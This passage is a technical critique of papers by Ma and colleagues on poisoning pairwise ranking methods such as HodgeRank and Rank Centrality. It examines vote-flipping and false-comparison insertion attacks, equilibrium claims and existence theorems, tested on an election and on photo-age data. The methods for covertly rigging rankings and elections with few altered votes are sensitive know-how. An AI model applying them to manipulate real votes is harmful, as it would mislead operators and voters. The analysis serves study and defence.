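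π_i P_ij = π_j P_ji.

Summing this over i gives the condition on π above, so a walk that balances for each pair also balances as a whole. *Markov processes on a circular lattice* (2026) uses this common technique to build a walk around a ring with any desired distribution, as long as every position has positive probability.

Negahban and colleagues designed Rank Centrality so that its walk would be reversible if the shares of wins followed the Bradley-Terry-Luce model exactly. An attacker can therefore make the ranker return target scores π by giving item i a share π_i/(π_i + π_j) of the wins in each pair (i, j).

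Ma and colleagues look among all the walks with the right π for one whose worst-case asymptotic variance is as small as possible. The idea comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate averages by following a random walk. If each item has a number and we average those numbers along the walk, the asymptotic variance describes how much the average still fluctuates after many steps. The worst case is the set of numbers, on a fixed scale, that makes this fluctuation largest. Ma and colleagues hope that a walk with a small worst-case variance will also hold up against votes the attacker can't see.

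In 1992, Arnoldo Frigessi and co-authors found the reversible walk with the lowest worst-case variance, 1 − 2π_min, where π_min is the lowest target score. The construction starts with the item that has this score. The walker never stays there and moves to the other items in proportion to their target scores. From each of those items, it returns with probability π_min/(1 − π_min). The construction then repeats this procedure among the remaining items.

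*On the asymptotic variance of reversible Markov chain without cycles* (2017) notes, in reviewing earlier results, that irreversible walks can do better. If π_max is the highest target score, the lowest possible value is (π_max − π_min)/(π_max + π_min). In Ma and colleagues' construction, the walker only climbs or stays where it is until it reaches the top item, and it can drop back down only from there. Their general formula has a minus sign in one denominator where the proof has a plus, and as printed it gives negative probabilities.

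This criterion has little to do with Rank Centrality, because the ranker computes the long-run shares directly instead of averaging over a walker's path. A walk that settles quickly tends to have shares less sensitive to small changes in P, but none of the theorems bounds the effect of hidden votes.

Turning the walk into votes is also a problem, because Rank Centrality uses only the share of wins within each pair and scales these shares so that P_ij + P_ji is the same for every pair that voters have compared. The attacker's walks don't have this property. If the attacker supplies votes in proportion to its walk's probabilities, the ranker keeps only their ratio within each pair.

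A reversible walk keeps its long-run shares after rescaling because the ratio of P_ij to P_ji is always π_j/π_i. Rescaling turns every reversible walk with the same target into the same walk, so minimising the variance changes only how many votes each pair gets. This matters only when hidden votes mix with the poisoned ones. An irreversible walk has different ratios, so rescaling changes its long-run shares. The table shows both attacks for target scores of 0.45 for B, 0.35 for A and 0.20 for C.

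| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case variance of the attacker's walk | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B's share of wins over A | 56% | 77% |
| A's share of wins over C | 64% | 100% |
| B's share of wins over C | 69% | 22% |
| Scores the ranker returns for B, A and C | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.23 |

The irreversible walk has the lower variance, but its votes form a cycle and the wrong item wins. The two fixed-point theorems hold for the attacker's own matrix, but the ranker never observes that matrix when the walk is irreversible.

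Neither attack minimizes the change to the votes. The projection method for HodgeRank also works for Rank Centrality if the attacker only flips votes, although Ma and colleagues argue that it doesn't carry over because Rank Centrality's eigenvector problem does not involve the votes directly. Flipping votes keeps the number of votes in each pair fixed, so each P_ij is proportional to a number of wins and the condition on π is linear in the votes. The attacker could project onto the votes that satisfy this condition, as with HodgeRank.

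### Is the fixed point a Nash equilibrium?

Ma and colleagues describe the target as a Nash equilibrium between the ranker and the attacker. To test this claim, suppose the ranker wants to minimize its loss on the votes it receives. The attacker wants B ranked first with as little change as possible, so every change lowers its payoff. Whether the claim holds depends on what the ranker chooses.

Suppose first that the ranker chooses scores. The proposed equilibrium is a gap of −0.2 together with votes of 3.69 to 5.54. The ranker has no reason to move, since −0.2 fits those votes best, but the attacker does. While the scores stay fixed, B is first whatever the votes are, so the attacker's best reply is to restore the votes to 6 to 4 and avoid the cost of the attack. The ranker would then prefer a gap of 0.2, after which neither player can gain by changing alone. This outcome, in which there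 is no attack, is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The claim still fails if the attacker can change votes without penalty. The attacker is then indifferent among all data sets, so any votes form an equilibrium with the scores that fit them best. The poisoned 4 to 6, the honest 6 to 4, and a 10 to 0 landslide for A are all equilibria, so the equilibrium concept gives no reason to expect the attacker's target.

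The claim does hold if the ranker commits to a rule. If that rule is HodgeRank, the attacker can change the scores by changing the votes. The least-change votes are then its best reply, provided that it wants exactly the target scores and would rather make the change than miss them. HodgeRank is also a best reply to those votes, since no other scores fit them better. The outcome is the same if the attacker moves first and the ranker then fits scores to the votes it receives.

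The proviso about exact scores matters because an attacker who only wants B on top, and who accepts a tie, would stop at 5 to 5. Half the squared distance, the measure that Ma and colleagues minimise, is 1 for the tie and 3.85 for the gap of −0.2. The full target is therefore an equilibrium only for an attacker who wants a gap of exactly −0.2 or has some reason to want a clear lead.

Even when the ranker chooses a rule and the attacker chooses the data, there are other equilibria. The ranker could fit the 6-to-4 votes by least squares and put A first on every other data set. The attacker would then leave the votes alone, and the ranker would have the best fit to them. This equilibrium depends on the ranker's threat to put A first even if the votes are 4 to 6, which a ranker who cares only about fit would not carry out. The equilibrium disappears if the attacker moves first and the ranker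 has not committed to a rule.

Ma and colleagues have thus shown that an attacker can reach its target against a known fitting rule. Their formal definition of the game obscures this because it uses the two mappings as the players' payoffs. A mapping from votes to scores describes what a ranker does, whereas a payoff should measure how much the ranker likes the result. Their general existence theorem, a version of Glicksberg's, establishes at most that some equilibrium in mixed strategies exists, not that the target is an equilibrium.

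### Simulated votes

For their tests, Ma and colleagues made the attacker's target list by moving one item to the top of the clean ranking and keeping the rest in order. They report the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the place that item reached after the attack, so 1 means success and 0.25 means fourth place. They also report Kendall's τ, which compares the poisoned ranking with the target list rather than the true order, so a high value is good for the attacker.

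The simulations used ten items and 50 random sets of votes, and the favourite was the item in second place. Three simpler attacks changed the same number of votes. The first made random changes. The second added comparisons that agreed with the target list and removed those that disagreed. The third was similar but used the Bradley-Terry-Luce probabilities implied by the target scores to choose which comparisons to add.

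Only the new methods reliably put the favourite first with τ close to 1, although the irreversible attack often failed to make the favourite win when the ranker revealed only the order of the items. The comparison shows that choosing votes well matters, but the baselines were rather weak. The second one spread its changes over all pairs, including many that already agreed with the target. Ma and colleagues did not test a more natural baseline that would change only the favourite's own comparisons, as the least-change solution nearly does in the three-item example.

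In one simulated attack on HodgeRank, the clean ranking ran from item 10 at the top to item 1 at the bottom, and the attacker wanted item 9 on top. The attacker removed 40 of item 10's wins over item 9 and gave item 9 more wins over several other items. It also removed some of the lower items' wins over item 10, which kept item 10 in second place despite the loss of those 40 wins.

The correlation between the original and the poisoned weights was 0.999. Ma and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that minor changes can arrange the ranking at will, since the attack swapped the top two items, which is about the easiest change to make. Correlation is also a poor way to detect tampering, because it would stay at 1 even if every vote were doubled. An operator who looked at the votes between the top two items would have a fair chance of noticing that 40 were missing.

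### Real votes

The real data were the Meath election and the age comparisons from the 2021 tests. Ma and colleagues tried four favourites in the election and five among the photographs. It is unclear from their labels whether these items started near the top or bottom of the list, and the results are much more impressive if they started near the bottom. The table gives the number of favourites that came first, with the range of τ in brackets.

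| Data and attack | All votes, scores known | All votes, only order known | Some votes, scores known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, HodgeRank | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) |
| Election, Rank Centrality, reversible | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 4 (1.00) |
| Election, Rank Centrality, irreversible | 0 of 4 (0.56 to 0.91) | 0 of 4 (0.27 to 0.34) | 0 of 4 (0.56 to 0.91) |
| Age, HodgeRank | 5 of 5 (0.16 to 0.34) | 4 of 5 (0.01 to 0.16) | 5 of 5 (0.06 to 0.22) |
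| Age, Rank Centrality, reversible | 5 of 5 (0.52 to 0.68) | 3 of 5 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 5 of 5 (0.29 to 0.60) |
| Age, Rank Centrality, irreversible | 5 of 5 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0 of 5 (0.02 to 0.43) | 0 of 5 (0.08 to 0.56) |

On the election data the first two attacks worked perfectly. The irreversible attack failed every time, even when the attacker had all the votes and the exact scores, and the attacker's favourite finished third or fourth. Ma and colleagues attributed its failure in the simulations to the complicated construction of the matrix. The mismatch between the attacker's walk and the ranker's rescaling is a more specific explanation, and it also fits the success of the reversible attack on the same data.

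The results for the photographs fit Theorem 2 less well. With every vote and the exact scores, HodgeRank should have returned the whole target list, for a τ of 1. It put the favourite first each time, but τ was never above 0.34, so the attack did not reach its fixed point. At least a third of all pairs were in the wrong order. Rounding is unlikely to be the cause, because it moves each weight by at most half a vote, usually in directions that partly cancel, and the average photograph appears in more than 500 comparisons. The poisoned votes probably did not satisfy the linear condition even before rounding.

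On the photographs, knowing only the order weakened at least the first two attacks more than missing some of the votes did. In the order-only test, the attacker made up scores from the items' places in the list, which may be scores that no votes can produce. It held all the votes, so it could have computed the exact scores instead.

Only the attacker used an irreversible matrix in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the results don't support their suggestion that spectral ranking with such a matrix might resist targeted attacks. The ranker used ordinary Rank Centrality in both tests, and on the election data the attack with a reversible matrix succeeded in all twelve runs. The failure of the irreversible attack doesn't protect an operator, because an attacker can use the reversible one instead.

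None of these attackers had a budget limiting how many votes they could change. Ma and colleagues call this "a kind of favoritism" towards the attacker and leave limited budgets to later work. Their tables for the real data omit the number of votes each attack changed, so the success rates don't show whether electing the chosen candidate took a few hundred false comparisons out of 652,817 or a large share of the total.

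## Adding false comparisons while data are being collected

The attackers in the 2021 and 2022 models wait until the ranker has all the votes and then rewrite some of them. In practice this would often be too late, because the ballots are already in a sealed box or a company's security protects the stored votes. In their 2024 model, Ma and colleagues therefore let the attacker add false comparisons while true ones, which it can't foresee, are still arriving. Collection can take a long time and often happens in the open, and checking where a comparison came from takes far more work than inventing one. This attack suits online votes better than sport, where an outsider can neither add matches to the records nor change them.

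Later honest votes can undo the effect of added false votes. Suppose A leads B by 6 to 4 and the attacker adds three wins for B, which puts B ahead by 7 to 6. If ten more honest votes arrive and also split 6 to 4, A leads again by 12 to 11. Even to maintain a tie, the attacker has to add two false votes for every ten honest ones.

HodgeRank gives the same scores whatever order the votes arrive in. An attacker who knew when voting would close could therefore wait until the last minute, check how far ahead the leading item was, and add just enough votes to overturn its lead. Attacking earlier makes sense if the closing time is unknown, or if the attacker can add only a few votes at a time.

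### A game under uncertainty

Neither player knows the distribution of the final mixture of true and false comparisons. Each one, written r, therefore solves

min over a_r, max over P in 𝒫_r: E[f_r(a_r, a_−r, π_r, w)],

where the weights w follow the distribution P. Here a_r lists how many comparisons of each kind player r selects, a_−r is the other player's list, and π_r is the ranking that r wants. The loss f_r measures how far the aggregated ranking is from π_r. The uncertainty set 𝒫_r contains the distributions that player r considers possible, and the player prepares for the one with the highest expected loss. A distributionally robust equilibrium is a pair of choices that solve both players' problems at once. Ma and colleagues prove that one exists under certain conditions, but existence alone doesn't settle whose ranking comes out.

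The ranker and the attacker may prepare for opposite worst cases. Suppose A leads B by 6 votes to 4, ten honest votes are still to come, and both players think A's expected share of them is between 5 and 7. The attacker prepares for 7, which would make the total 13 to 7, and plans six false votes for B to force a tie. The ranker, who wants A first, prepares for 5, which would leave A only two votes ahead before any attack. If A gets 6 of the ten votes, the six false votes give B a 14 to 12 win instead of a tie.

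A ranker who knows about the attack can respond only by collecting more honest comparisons, and may need many to offset each false one. When A wins 60% of honest votes, each extra vote adds 0.2 to A's lead on average, so the ranker needs five to offset one false vote. If A wins only 51%, the ranker needs fifty.

A ranker who is unaware of the attack minimises the expected loss under the honest distribution. This objective includes neither the attacker's choice nor the uncertainty set. The attacker then has to anticipate only the future honest votes, not the ranker's response to the attack.

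### Keeping a random sample

Ma and colleagues say that analysing this game's equilibrium is "really challenging" without knowledge of the honest distribution. They instead study a ranker that keeps a random sample of the mixed stream, using one of two standard methods. Bernoulli sampling keeps each comparison independently with the same probability p. Reservoir sampling keeps exactly k comparisons. It stores the first k, then stores each later comparison, the i-th in the stream, with probability k/i, replacing a randomly chosen stored one.

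A sample is representative if the share of each kind of comparison, such as "B beats A", differs by at most ε between the sample and the whole stream. A sampling method is (ε, δ)-representative if it produces such a sample with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper gives values of p and k that are sufficient for this when the stream has T comparisons among n items. In the table, M is the number of different kinds of comparison in the stream, which is at most n(n − 1), and c is an unspecified constant.

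| Honest part of the stream | Bernoulli sampling, p at least | Reservoir sampling, k at least |
|---|---|---|
| Does not react to the past | c [log n(n − 1) + ln(1/δ)] / (ε²T) | c [log n(n − 1) + ln(1/δ)] / ε² |
| Reacts to the past | 10 [ln M + ln(4/δ)] / (ε²T) | 10 [ln M + ln(2/δ)] / ε² |

The bounds in the second row come from *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019), where the reservoir bound has a factor of only 2. With ten items and both ε and δ at 0.05, that version requires a reservoir of about 6,600 comparisons, while the 2024 version requires about 33,000.

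Ben-Eliezer and Yogev showed that, for some data, an attacker who watches the sample as it grows can make it unrepresentative. Suppose the stream consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker starts with 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the attacker next submits the midpoint of the upper half, and otherwise the midpoint of the lower half. The attacker continues halving the remaining range in this way, so every new number is larger than all those the sampler has kept and smaller than all those it has rejected. A Bernoulli sample therefore ends up with exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, and its median is far too low.

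The number of different values this attack needs grows exponentially with the length of the stream. Ten items give only 90 kinds of comparison, so someone attacking a ranking soon runs out of new ones.

The proof that sampling works in such cases rests on the fact that the sampler tosses a fresh coin after each comparison arrives. For Bernoulli sampling, take one kind of comparison and follow the quantity

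Z = (number kept)/(pT) − (number in the stream so far)/T.

When another comparison of this kind arrives, the second term grows by 1/T. The first grows by 1/(pT) with probability p, so it also grows by 1/T on average. The attacker therefore can't push Z up or down on average, whatever it has seen and whatever it submits. A process with this property is called a martingale, and standard inequalities show that a martingale with small enough steps is unlikely to move far from its starting point. Adding up the probabilities of failure for all M kinds of comparison produces the term ln M in the bound.

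The attacker in this proof chooses the entire stream and sees everything the sampler has stored, so the bounds also cover the weaker attacker of 2024. These bounds apply to the sample at the end of the stream, but an operator who publishes a live ranking needs a representative sample at every moment. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a slightly larger reservoir is enough for this.

The first row of the table relies on classical results for streams fixed in advance. But Ma and colleagues require only the honest comparisons to be independent of the past, and their attacker reacts to what it sees. The second row is therefore the safe one to use, even when the ranker is unaware of the attack.

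Theorem 2 also makes the two situations look more alike than they need to. The classical bound depends on the VC dimension, which measures how finely a family of sets can divide the data. Ma and colleagues put this dimension at log n(n − 1), but for single kinds of comparison it is 1, however many items there are. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) presents Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's proofs and cites later work that relates the sample size for reactive streams to a similar quantity, the Littlestone dimension. This is also 1 for single kinds of comparison, so the required sample size need not grow with the number of items in either case.

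The guarantee allows an error of 5 percentage points, but with ten items the average kind of comparison makes up only 1.1% of the stream, so the error could exceed the share being estimated. Real samples do better, because the errors for rare kinds are smaller than the bound allows. The wording of the 2024 paper's definition is also a problem. It compares the stream and the sample by the share of comparisons that belong to the mixed source. Every comparison belongs to that source, so both shares are 100% and any sample passes. The theorem is meaningful only under Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's definition, which tests each kind of comparison separately.

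### A faithful sample of a polluted stream

Suppose the honest votes favour A by 600 to 400 and the attacker adds 300 wins for B. The stream now favours B by 700 to 600, and a representative sample of 130 votes will contain about 70 for B and 60 for A. B is therefore likely to win even though the sampler worked correctly. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attacker wants a sample that misrepresents the stream, whereas the 2024 attacker has already changed the stream and wants the sample to reflect it. Ma and colleagues accordingly attribute the "vulnerability" of these methods to their representativeness.

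They also conclude from Theorem 2 that the mixed source could be an equilibrium that favours the attacker, provided the distribution of the mixture matches the one the attacker wants. The attacker's advantage depends entirely on that condition. If the attacker can add only one false vote for every ten honest ones, the count in the example is 6 to 5 and A stays ahead. Theorem 2 still holds for that stream, so the sample preserves A's victory.

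How much false data the attacker needs depends on which comparisons it adds. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacker could draw them from a Bradley-Terry-Luce model with the target scores. If the honest votes split 6 to 4 for A and the target is 4 to 6, the false votes would also split 4 to 6.

| Aim | All false votes for B | False votes split 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 2 per 10 honest votes | 10 per 10 honest votes |
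| Exactly 4 to 6 overall | 5 per 10 honest votes | Impossible while any honest votes remain |

The attacker's votes must therefore overcome A's lead, but they need not outnumber the honest votes. To force a tie, an attacker who imitates the target distribution needs five times as many votes as one who always votes for B.

The argument from sampling to equilibrium has another gap, because Theorem 2 involves no losses or alternative choices. A sampler that copies the stream faithfully will do so whether or not the players who produced it were making their best replies.

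### When the attacker stops

An attacker who floods the stream may alert the operator, so the 2024 model gives every insertion a cost. The attacker minimises the expected value of

χS + D,

where S is the number of insertions and D the number of pairs that the final ranking puts in a different order from the target. The constant χ is the cost of one insertion, measured in misordered pairs. At χ = 0.01, a hundred insertions are as bad for the attacker as one pair in the wrong order.

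The attacker's policy has a rule for choosing comparisons and a rule for stopping. The attacker stops when the data make the order of every pair clear enough. For each pair, the attacker finds the best-fitting scores with each item ahead of the other, then compares how probable the data are under the two fits. The logarithms of these probabilities must differ by a threshold somewhat above |ln χ|, so a smaller penalty per insertion leads to a longer attack. If B has seven wins and A has six, the difference is 0.04, far below the |ln χ| of 4.6 at χ = 0.01.

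Ma and colleagues prove that this policy is asymptotically optimal for an attacker who sees the whole stream, meaning that the ratio of its expected total cost to the lowest possible one approaches 1 as χ approaches zero. The number of insertions grows roughly in proportion to |ln χ|, so reducing χ from 0.01 to 0.0001 about doubles it. The result applies to attackers whose cost per insertion is close to zero, and doesn't show how far from optimal the policy is when that cost is high.

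The policy and much of the proof come from work by Xi Chen, Yunxiao Chen and Xiaoou Li on learning a ranking from few comparisons. That work assumes that a single set of scores generates all the outcomes. The 2024 proof keeps this assumption, so it leaves out the honest votes that work against the attacker. The stopping rule also reflects the earlier work, because it uses the size of the difference between the two fits and ignores its sign. This suits someone who wants to learn which item is better. But when every ranking is possible, as the proof also requires, the rule would make an attacker stop even when their favourite was clearly losing.

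An attacker who sees only part of the stream is supposed to use more cautious scores, which allow for any data within a given Wasserstein distance of what it has seen. As written, however, the problem selects the data that maximize the likelihood, the most optimistic case. The formula Ma and colleagues print also differs from the last line of its proof. The printed formula happens to produce cautious scores anyway, because it amounts to adding the same small number of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair.

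### The experiments

The simulation used ten items and 744 honest comparisons, which Ma and colleagues arranged in 50 different orders. The attacker wanted to move the third item to the top, swap the fifth and sixth, and keep the rest of the list much as it was. It had 75 turns, each with an 80% chance of seeing the new honest data. If it saw the data, it could insert five comparisons.

Three simpler attackers served as baselines. The random attacker added comparisons of any kind. The straightforward attacker added comparisons that agreed with the target list. The greedy attacker added only wins for the favourite, spread evenly over its opponents.

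Kendall's τ again compares the final list with the target. An attacker who did nothing would score 0.82, because only four of the 45 pairs differ between the original list and the target. The favourite would stay in third place. The random attacker did slightly worse, averaging 0.77. Against HodgeRank, the greedy attacker typically got the favourite to second place, while the new method put the favourite first and reproduced the whole target list in nearly every trial. Against Rank Centrality, the new method usually put the favourite first but did not reproduce the whole list.

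Ma and colleagues then used the age comparisons and the Meath election from their earlier papers. For each, they tried three favourites, ranked second, third and fourth in the reference order. The table shows how many favourites finished first, with the range of τ in brackets.

| Data and ranker | Random | Straightforward | Greedy | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, HodgeRank | 0 of 3 (0.25 to 0.37) | 0 of 3 (0.52 to 0.64) | 2 of 3 (0.38 to 0.52) | 3 of 3 (0.44 to 0.55) |
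| Age, Rank Centrality | 0 of 3 (0.14 to 0.39) | 0 of 3 (0.23 to 0.44) | 1 of 3 (0.24 to 0.55) | 3 of 3 (0.36 to 0.67) |
| Election, HodgeRank | 0 of 3 (0.58 to 0.93) | 0 of 3 (0.58 to 0.97) | 2 of 3 (0.87 to 0.98) | 3 of 3 (1.00) |
| Election, Rank Centrality | 0 of 3 (0.58 to 0.93) | 0 of 3 (0.58 to 0.93) | 1 of 3 (0.49 to 0.93) | 3 of 3 (1.00) |

The new method chose the winner every time, while the greedy attacker did so in half the cases. Against HodgeRank on the age data, the straightforward attacker came closer to the target list than the new method did, but it never got the favourite to the top. None of the favourites started below fourth place, so these tests don't show whether the method could promote an item from the bottom.

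The experiments also leave out most of the theory. Ma and colleagues removed the sampling step, arguing that rankers usually sample enough and that an attacker can try again if the sampler rejects a comparison. They replaced the ranker's moves with a random procedure, so no ranker responded to the attack. They set the number of insertions per turn by hand instead of using the stopping rule.

In the simulation, the attacker's results improved over the turns and then levelled off, which Ma and colleagues interpret as an equilibrium in the attacker's favour. But if honest and false comparisons arrive at steady rates, their shares of the data and the resulting ranking will stabilise even if one player could do much better by choosing differently. Testing for an equilibrium would require letting the ranker respond and checking whether either side could still gain.

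The number of false comparisons matters most for judging the threat. The number of turns and the chance of seeing new data imply that the attacker would insert about 300 false comparisons in the simulation, 3,600 in the age data and 26,000 in the election. If all the honest comparisons entered the ranking, the false ones made up 29%, 31% and 4% of the total. But it is unclear how many honest comparisons arrived in each turn. If only one did, the false comparisons outnumbered the honest ones by four to one in the simulation and the election, and by nine to one in the age data.

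## When an equilibrium exists

Each of the three models comes with a theorem that its game has an equilibrium. The proofs rely on general results about games, most of them from around 1950, and votes and rankings do not always meet the conditions those results require.

### Fixed points of best replies

In the flipping game with 6 votes for A, 4 for B and up to two flips in either direction, let s be the number of flips towards B, with a negative s for flips towards A. Fractional flips are allowed for now. The ranker's best gap is (1 − s)/5. The attacker's best reply is s = 2 if the gap is positive and s = −2 if it is negative. If the gap is zero, every s from −2 to 2 is equally good. On a graph, the attacker's best replies form a step with a vertical side, and the ranker's form a sloping line that has to cross the step somewhere. The equilibrium is where the line crosses the vertical side,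 at s = 1 and a gap of 0.

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions. His theorem concerns a mapping F that assigns to each point x of a set X a set F(x) of points in X. If X is nonempty, compact and convex, every F(x) is nonempty and convex, and F has a closed graph, then some point x\* belongs to its own set F(x\*). In a game, x lists both players' choices and F(x) contains every pair of best replies to them, so a fixed point is a pair of mutual best replies. A closed graph means that if some choices approach a limit, and best replies to them also approach a limit, then the second limit is a best reply to the first.

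Nash applied this theorem in 1950 to games with finitely many choices. A player who may randomise chooses a list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is compact and convex. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, which makes each F(x) convex.

In 1952, Gerard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg separately extended the result to games with infinitely many choices, without requiring players to randomise. Each player's set of choices must be compact and convex, and the payoffs must be continuous. Each payoff must also be quasi-concave in the player's own choice, which means that a point between two choices is never worse than both of them. Concave payoffs and negated convex losses have this property. HodgeRank with fractional votes, limited flips and bounded scores meets these conditions. Unlike Sion's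 theorem, this theorem also applies when the players' interests are not opposed.

An equilibrium can disappear if any of the conditions fails. Suppose the attacker may flip any amount below one vote, so its set of choices excludes the boundary at one. The ranker's best gap is then always positive, so the attacker always wants to flip slightly more. No amount below one is the largest, so the game has no equilibrium. The game also has no equilibrium if the attacker maximizes the summed loss and may add unlimited votes, because one more vote on each side always raises the loss.

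Quasi-concavity fails in a game where the ranker tries to undo the attack blindly. The attacker flips up to two votes in either direction, and the ranker, who doesn't know how many, moves c votes back towards A before fitting the scores. Here c may be any number from −2 to 2. The ranker wants a small loss on the honest votes and the attacker wants a large one. That loss is

4.8 + 0.2(s − c)²,

so the ranker wants c to equal s, while the attacker wants s to be as far from c as possible. No pair of definite choices satisfies both. The attacker would rather be at either end of its range than in the middle, which is what quasi-concavity rules out. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker tosses a coin between two flips towards B and two towards A, and the ranker corrects nothing.

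### Whole votes

Real votes cannot be split, and whole numbers are not a convex set. In the 6-to-4 example this does no harm, because the equilibrium of one flip is already a whole number. It does matter if A leads by 6 votes to 5 and the attacker may flip one vote in either direction. The loss is now

5.5 + 5.5d² + (2s − 1)d,

and the ranker's best gap is (1 − 2s)/11.

| Votes supplied, A to B | Ranker's best gap | Attacker's best reply to that gap |
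|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0.09 | Flip one vote towards B |
| 5 to 6 | −0.09 | Flip one vote towards A |
| 7 to 4 | 0.27 | Flip one vote towards B |

In every row, the attacker wants to supply different votes from the ones that produced the gap, so there is no equilibrium in definite choices. The ranker's line still crosses the vertical side of the attacker's step, but at s = ½. When votes must be whole, that side is three separate dots, and the line passes between two of them.

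The attacker can get around this by randomising. If it flips one vote towards B with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the votes alone, the average is half a flip towards B and the ranker's best gap is 0. At that gap, all the attacker's options give the same loss of 5.5, so it has no reason to change. Other lotteries also work, such as flipping one vote towards B with probability ¾ and towards A with probability ¼, which has the same average. As before, the ranker has no reason to randomise.

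With whole votes and no lotteries, the order of moves matters again. If the ranker commits first to a gap of 0, the loss is 5.5. If the attacker must supply votes first, the ranker can fit them, and the loss is at most 5.45. The difference is 1/(2M) for M votes and a lead of one, so it falls to 0.0005 when A leads by 501 to 500. For large data sets, a fractional equilibrium therefore approximates the loss well.

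The equilibrium gap is 0, but the ranker never receives tied votes. A ranker who sees the votes before scoring them will fit either 6 to 5 or 5 to 6 and publish a winner. Refitting changed nothing at the equilibrium of the 6-to-4 game, but here it changes the published list, so this mixed equilibrium describes only a ranker who has to set the gap before seeing the votes.

Nash's theorem doesn't cover the example, because the ranker has infinitely many gaps to choose from. For this case, Glicksberg also proved that there is at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's set of choices is a compact metric space (a compact set with a notion of distance) and the payoffs are continuous. The set of choices needn't be convex, because the set of lotteries over those choices is. The theorem applies to the 6-to-5 game if the ranker's gap must lie between −1 and 1, as every least-squares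 gap between two items does anyway.

The supplement to the 2022 paper by Ma and colleagues gives a proof that shows where each condition is used. Compactness allows each set of choices to be covered by finitely many small regions. Continuity ensures that payoffs vary by at most a small amount φ within a region, so one choice can stand for the whole region. The resulting finite game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. In the original game, no player can gain more than 2φ by leaving that equilibrium. As the regions shrink, φ goes to zero, and compactness ensures that a subsequence of these approximate equilibria converges to an exact equilibrium.

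### The 2021 theorem

According to the 2021 theorem, the game has a distributionally robust equilibrium if both players' loss is HodgeRank's squared loss and the uncertainty set is a chi-squared or Wasserstein ball around the original data. Taken literally, this shared loss would have the attacker minimise what it is supposed to maximise. The model avoids this by treating the attacker's decision as a constant. The attack comes entirely from the uncertainty set, whose worst distribution replaces that decision.

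This leaves the theorem with little content. A player with only one choice always makes a best reply, so the only remaining requirement is that the ranker's scores minimise the worst-case loss. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a worst-case optimum exists, which is true because the ranker can ignore scores that are too far apart.

In the 6-to-5 game with whole votes, a gap of 0 is the ranker's worst-case optimum, although no definite votes form an equilibrium with it. A ranker that moves first needs only a worst-case optimum. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives separate conditions for leader-follower and Nash equilibria in a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary. Under some continuity conditions on the loss, a leader-follower equilibrium, in which the learner moves first, exists if the learner's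 parameter set is compact. The Nash result also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters. HodgeRank's loss is convex, but a neural network's generally isn't, so only the leader-follower result would carry over to a ranker that scores items with a neural network.

If votes can be fractional, Sion's theorem fills the gap in the 2021 result for both kinds of ball, so a saddle point exists. This result still doesn't apply to the dynamic attack, in which the ranker fits the clean votes instead of guarding against the worst ones.

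### The 2022 theorem

The 2022 existence theorem of Ma and colleagues is Glicksberg's theorem for what they call continuous operator games. Nash's proof uses Kakutani's theorem for both zero-sum and non-zero-sum games, but Ma and colleagues thought it could not be used for non-zero-sum games, so they chose Glicksberg's theorem instead. The Glicksberg paper they cite is titled *A further generalization of the Kakutani fixed point theorem*. They also object, correctly, that the set of rankings with a chosen winner is not convex, but this is easy to resolve by using scores, since the set of scores with that winner on top is convex.

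The game defined in the paper does not meet Glicksberg's conditions. The ranker may choose any list of n scores, and the paper calls this set, ℝⁿ, compact, but it is unbounded and therefore not compact. The payoffs are also lists of numbers, and the definition gives players no way to compare them, so neither (0.1, −0.1) nor (−0.1, 0.1) counts as better. The supplement switches to single numbers without changing the main definition. Finally, each payoff depends only on the player's own choice, so neither player has a reason to respond to the other. The proof in the supplement instead uses payoffs that depend on both players' choices, without acknowledging the change.

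These problems can be fixed by bounding the scores, limiting the number of votes, and changing the payoffs. The ranker's payoff becomes minus its fitting loss. The attacker's becomes minus the distance between the ranker's scores and the target, minus a penalty for the votes it changes. If that penalty is the squared change that Ma and colleagues minimise, and votes may be fractional, both payoffs are continuous and each is concave in that player's own choice. The theorem of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg then implies that there is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

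However, the repair does not help the attacker, because as long as the ranker chooses scores, the equilibrium that the repaired theorem guarantees is the one found earlier, with no attack.

The attacker's target can be an equilibrium only if the ranker chooses a rule, and bounded scores are then not enough to make the set of possible rules compact. For example, a rule can put A first up to a certain vote share and B first beyond it, with a continuous transition in between. A sequence of such rules with increasingly steep transitions approaches a sudden jump, which is not a continuous rule. Limiting how much one vote can change the scores makes the set compact again. Glicksberg's theorem then gives a mixed equilibrium, although that equilibrium might not involve an attack.

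### The 2024 theorem

In their 2024 theorem, Ma and colleagues assume that each player's loss is convex in that player's own action and has a finite expected value, and that each player's uncertainty set is weakly compact. Weak compactness means that any sequence of distributions in the set has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the set, so a worst case exists. If the number of comparisons is limited, there are only finitely many possible data sets, so any closed set of distributions over them is weakly compact.

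The difficulty comes from the actions, because each player chooses a whole number of comparisons of each kind, with no upper limit. Convexity requires the loss at the average of two choices to be at most the average of their losses, but a player cannot choose the average of 0 and 1 comparisons.

One can read the condition as meaning that the loss would be convex if fractions were allowed. Even then the theorem is false, as a small example shows. Two players each choose a whole number, a₁ and a₂, and their losses are

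(a₁ − a₂)² for player 1 and (a₁ + a₂ − 1)² for player 2.

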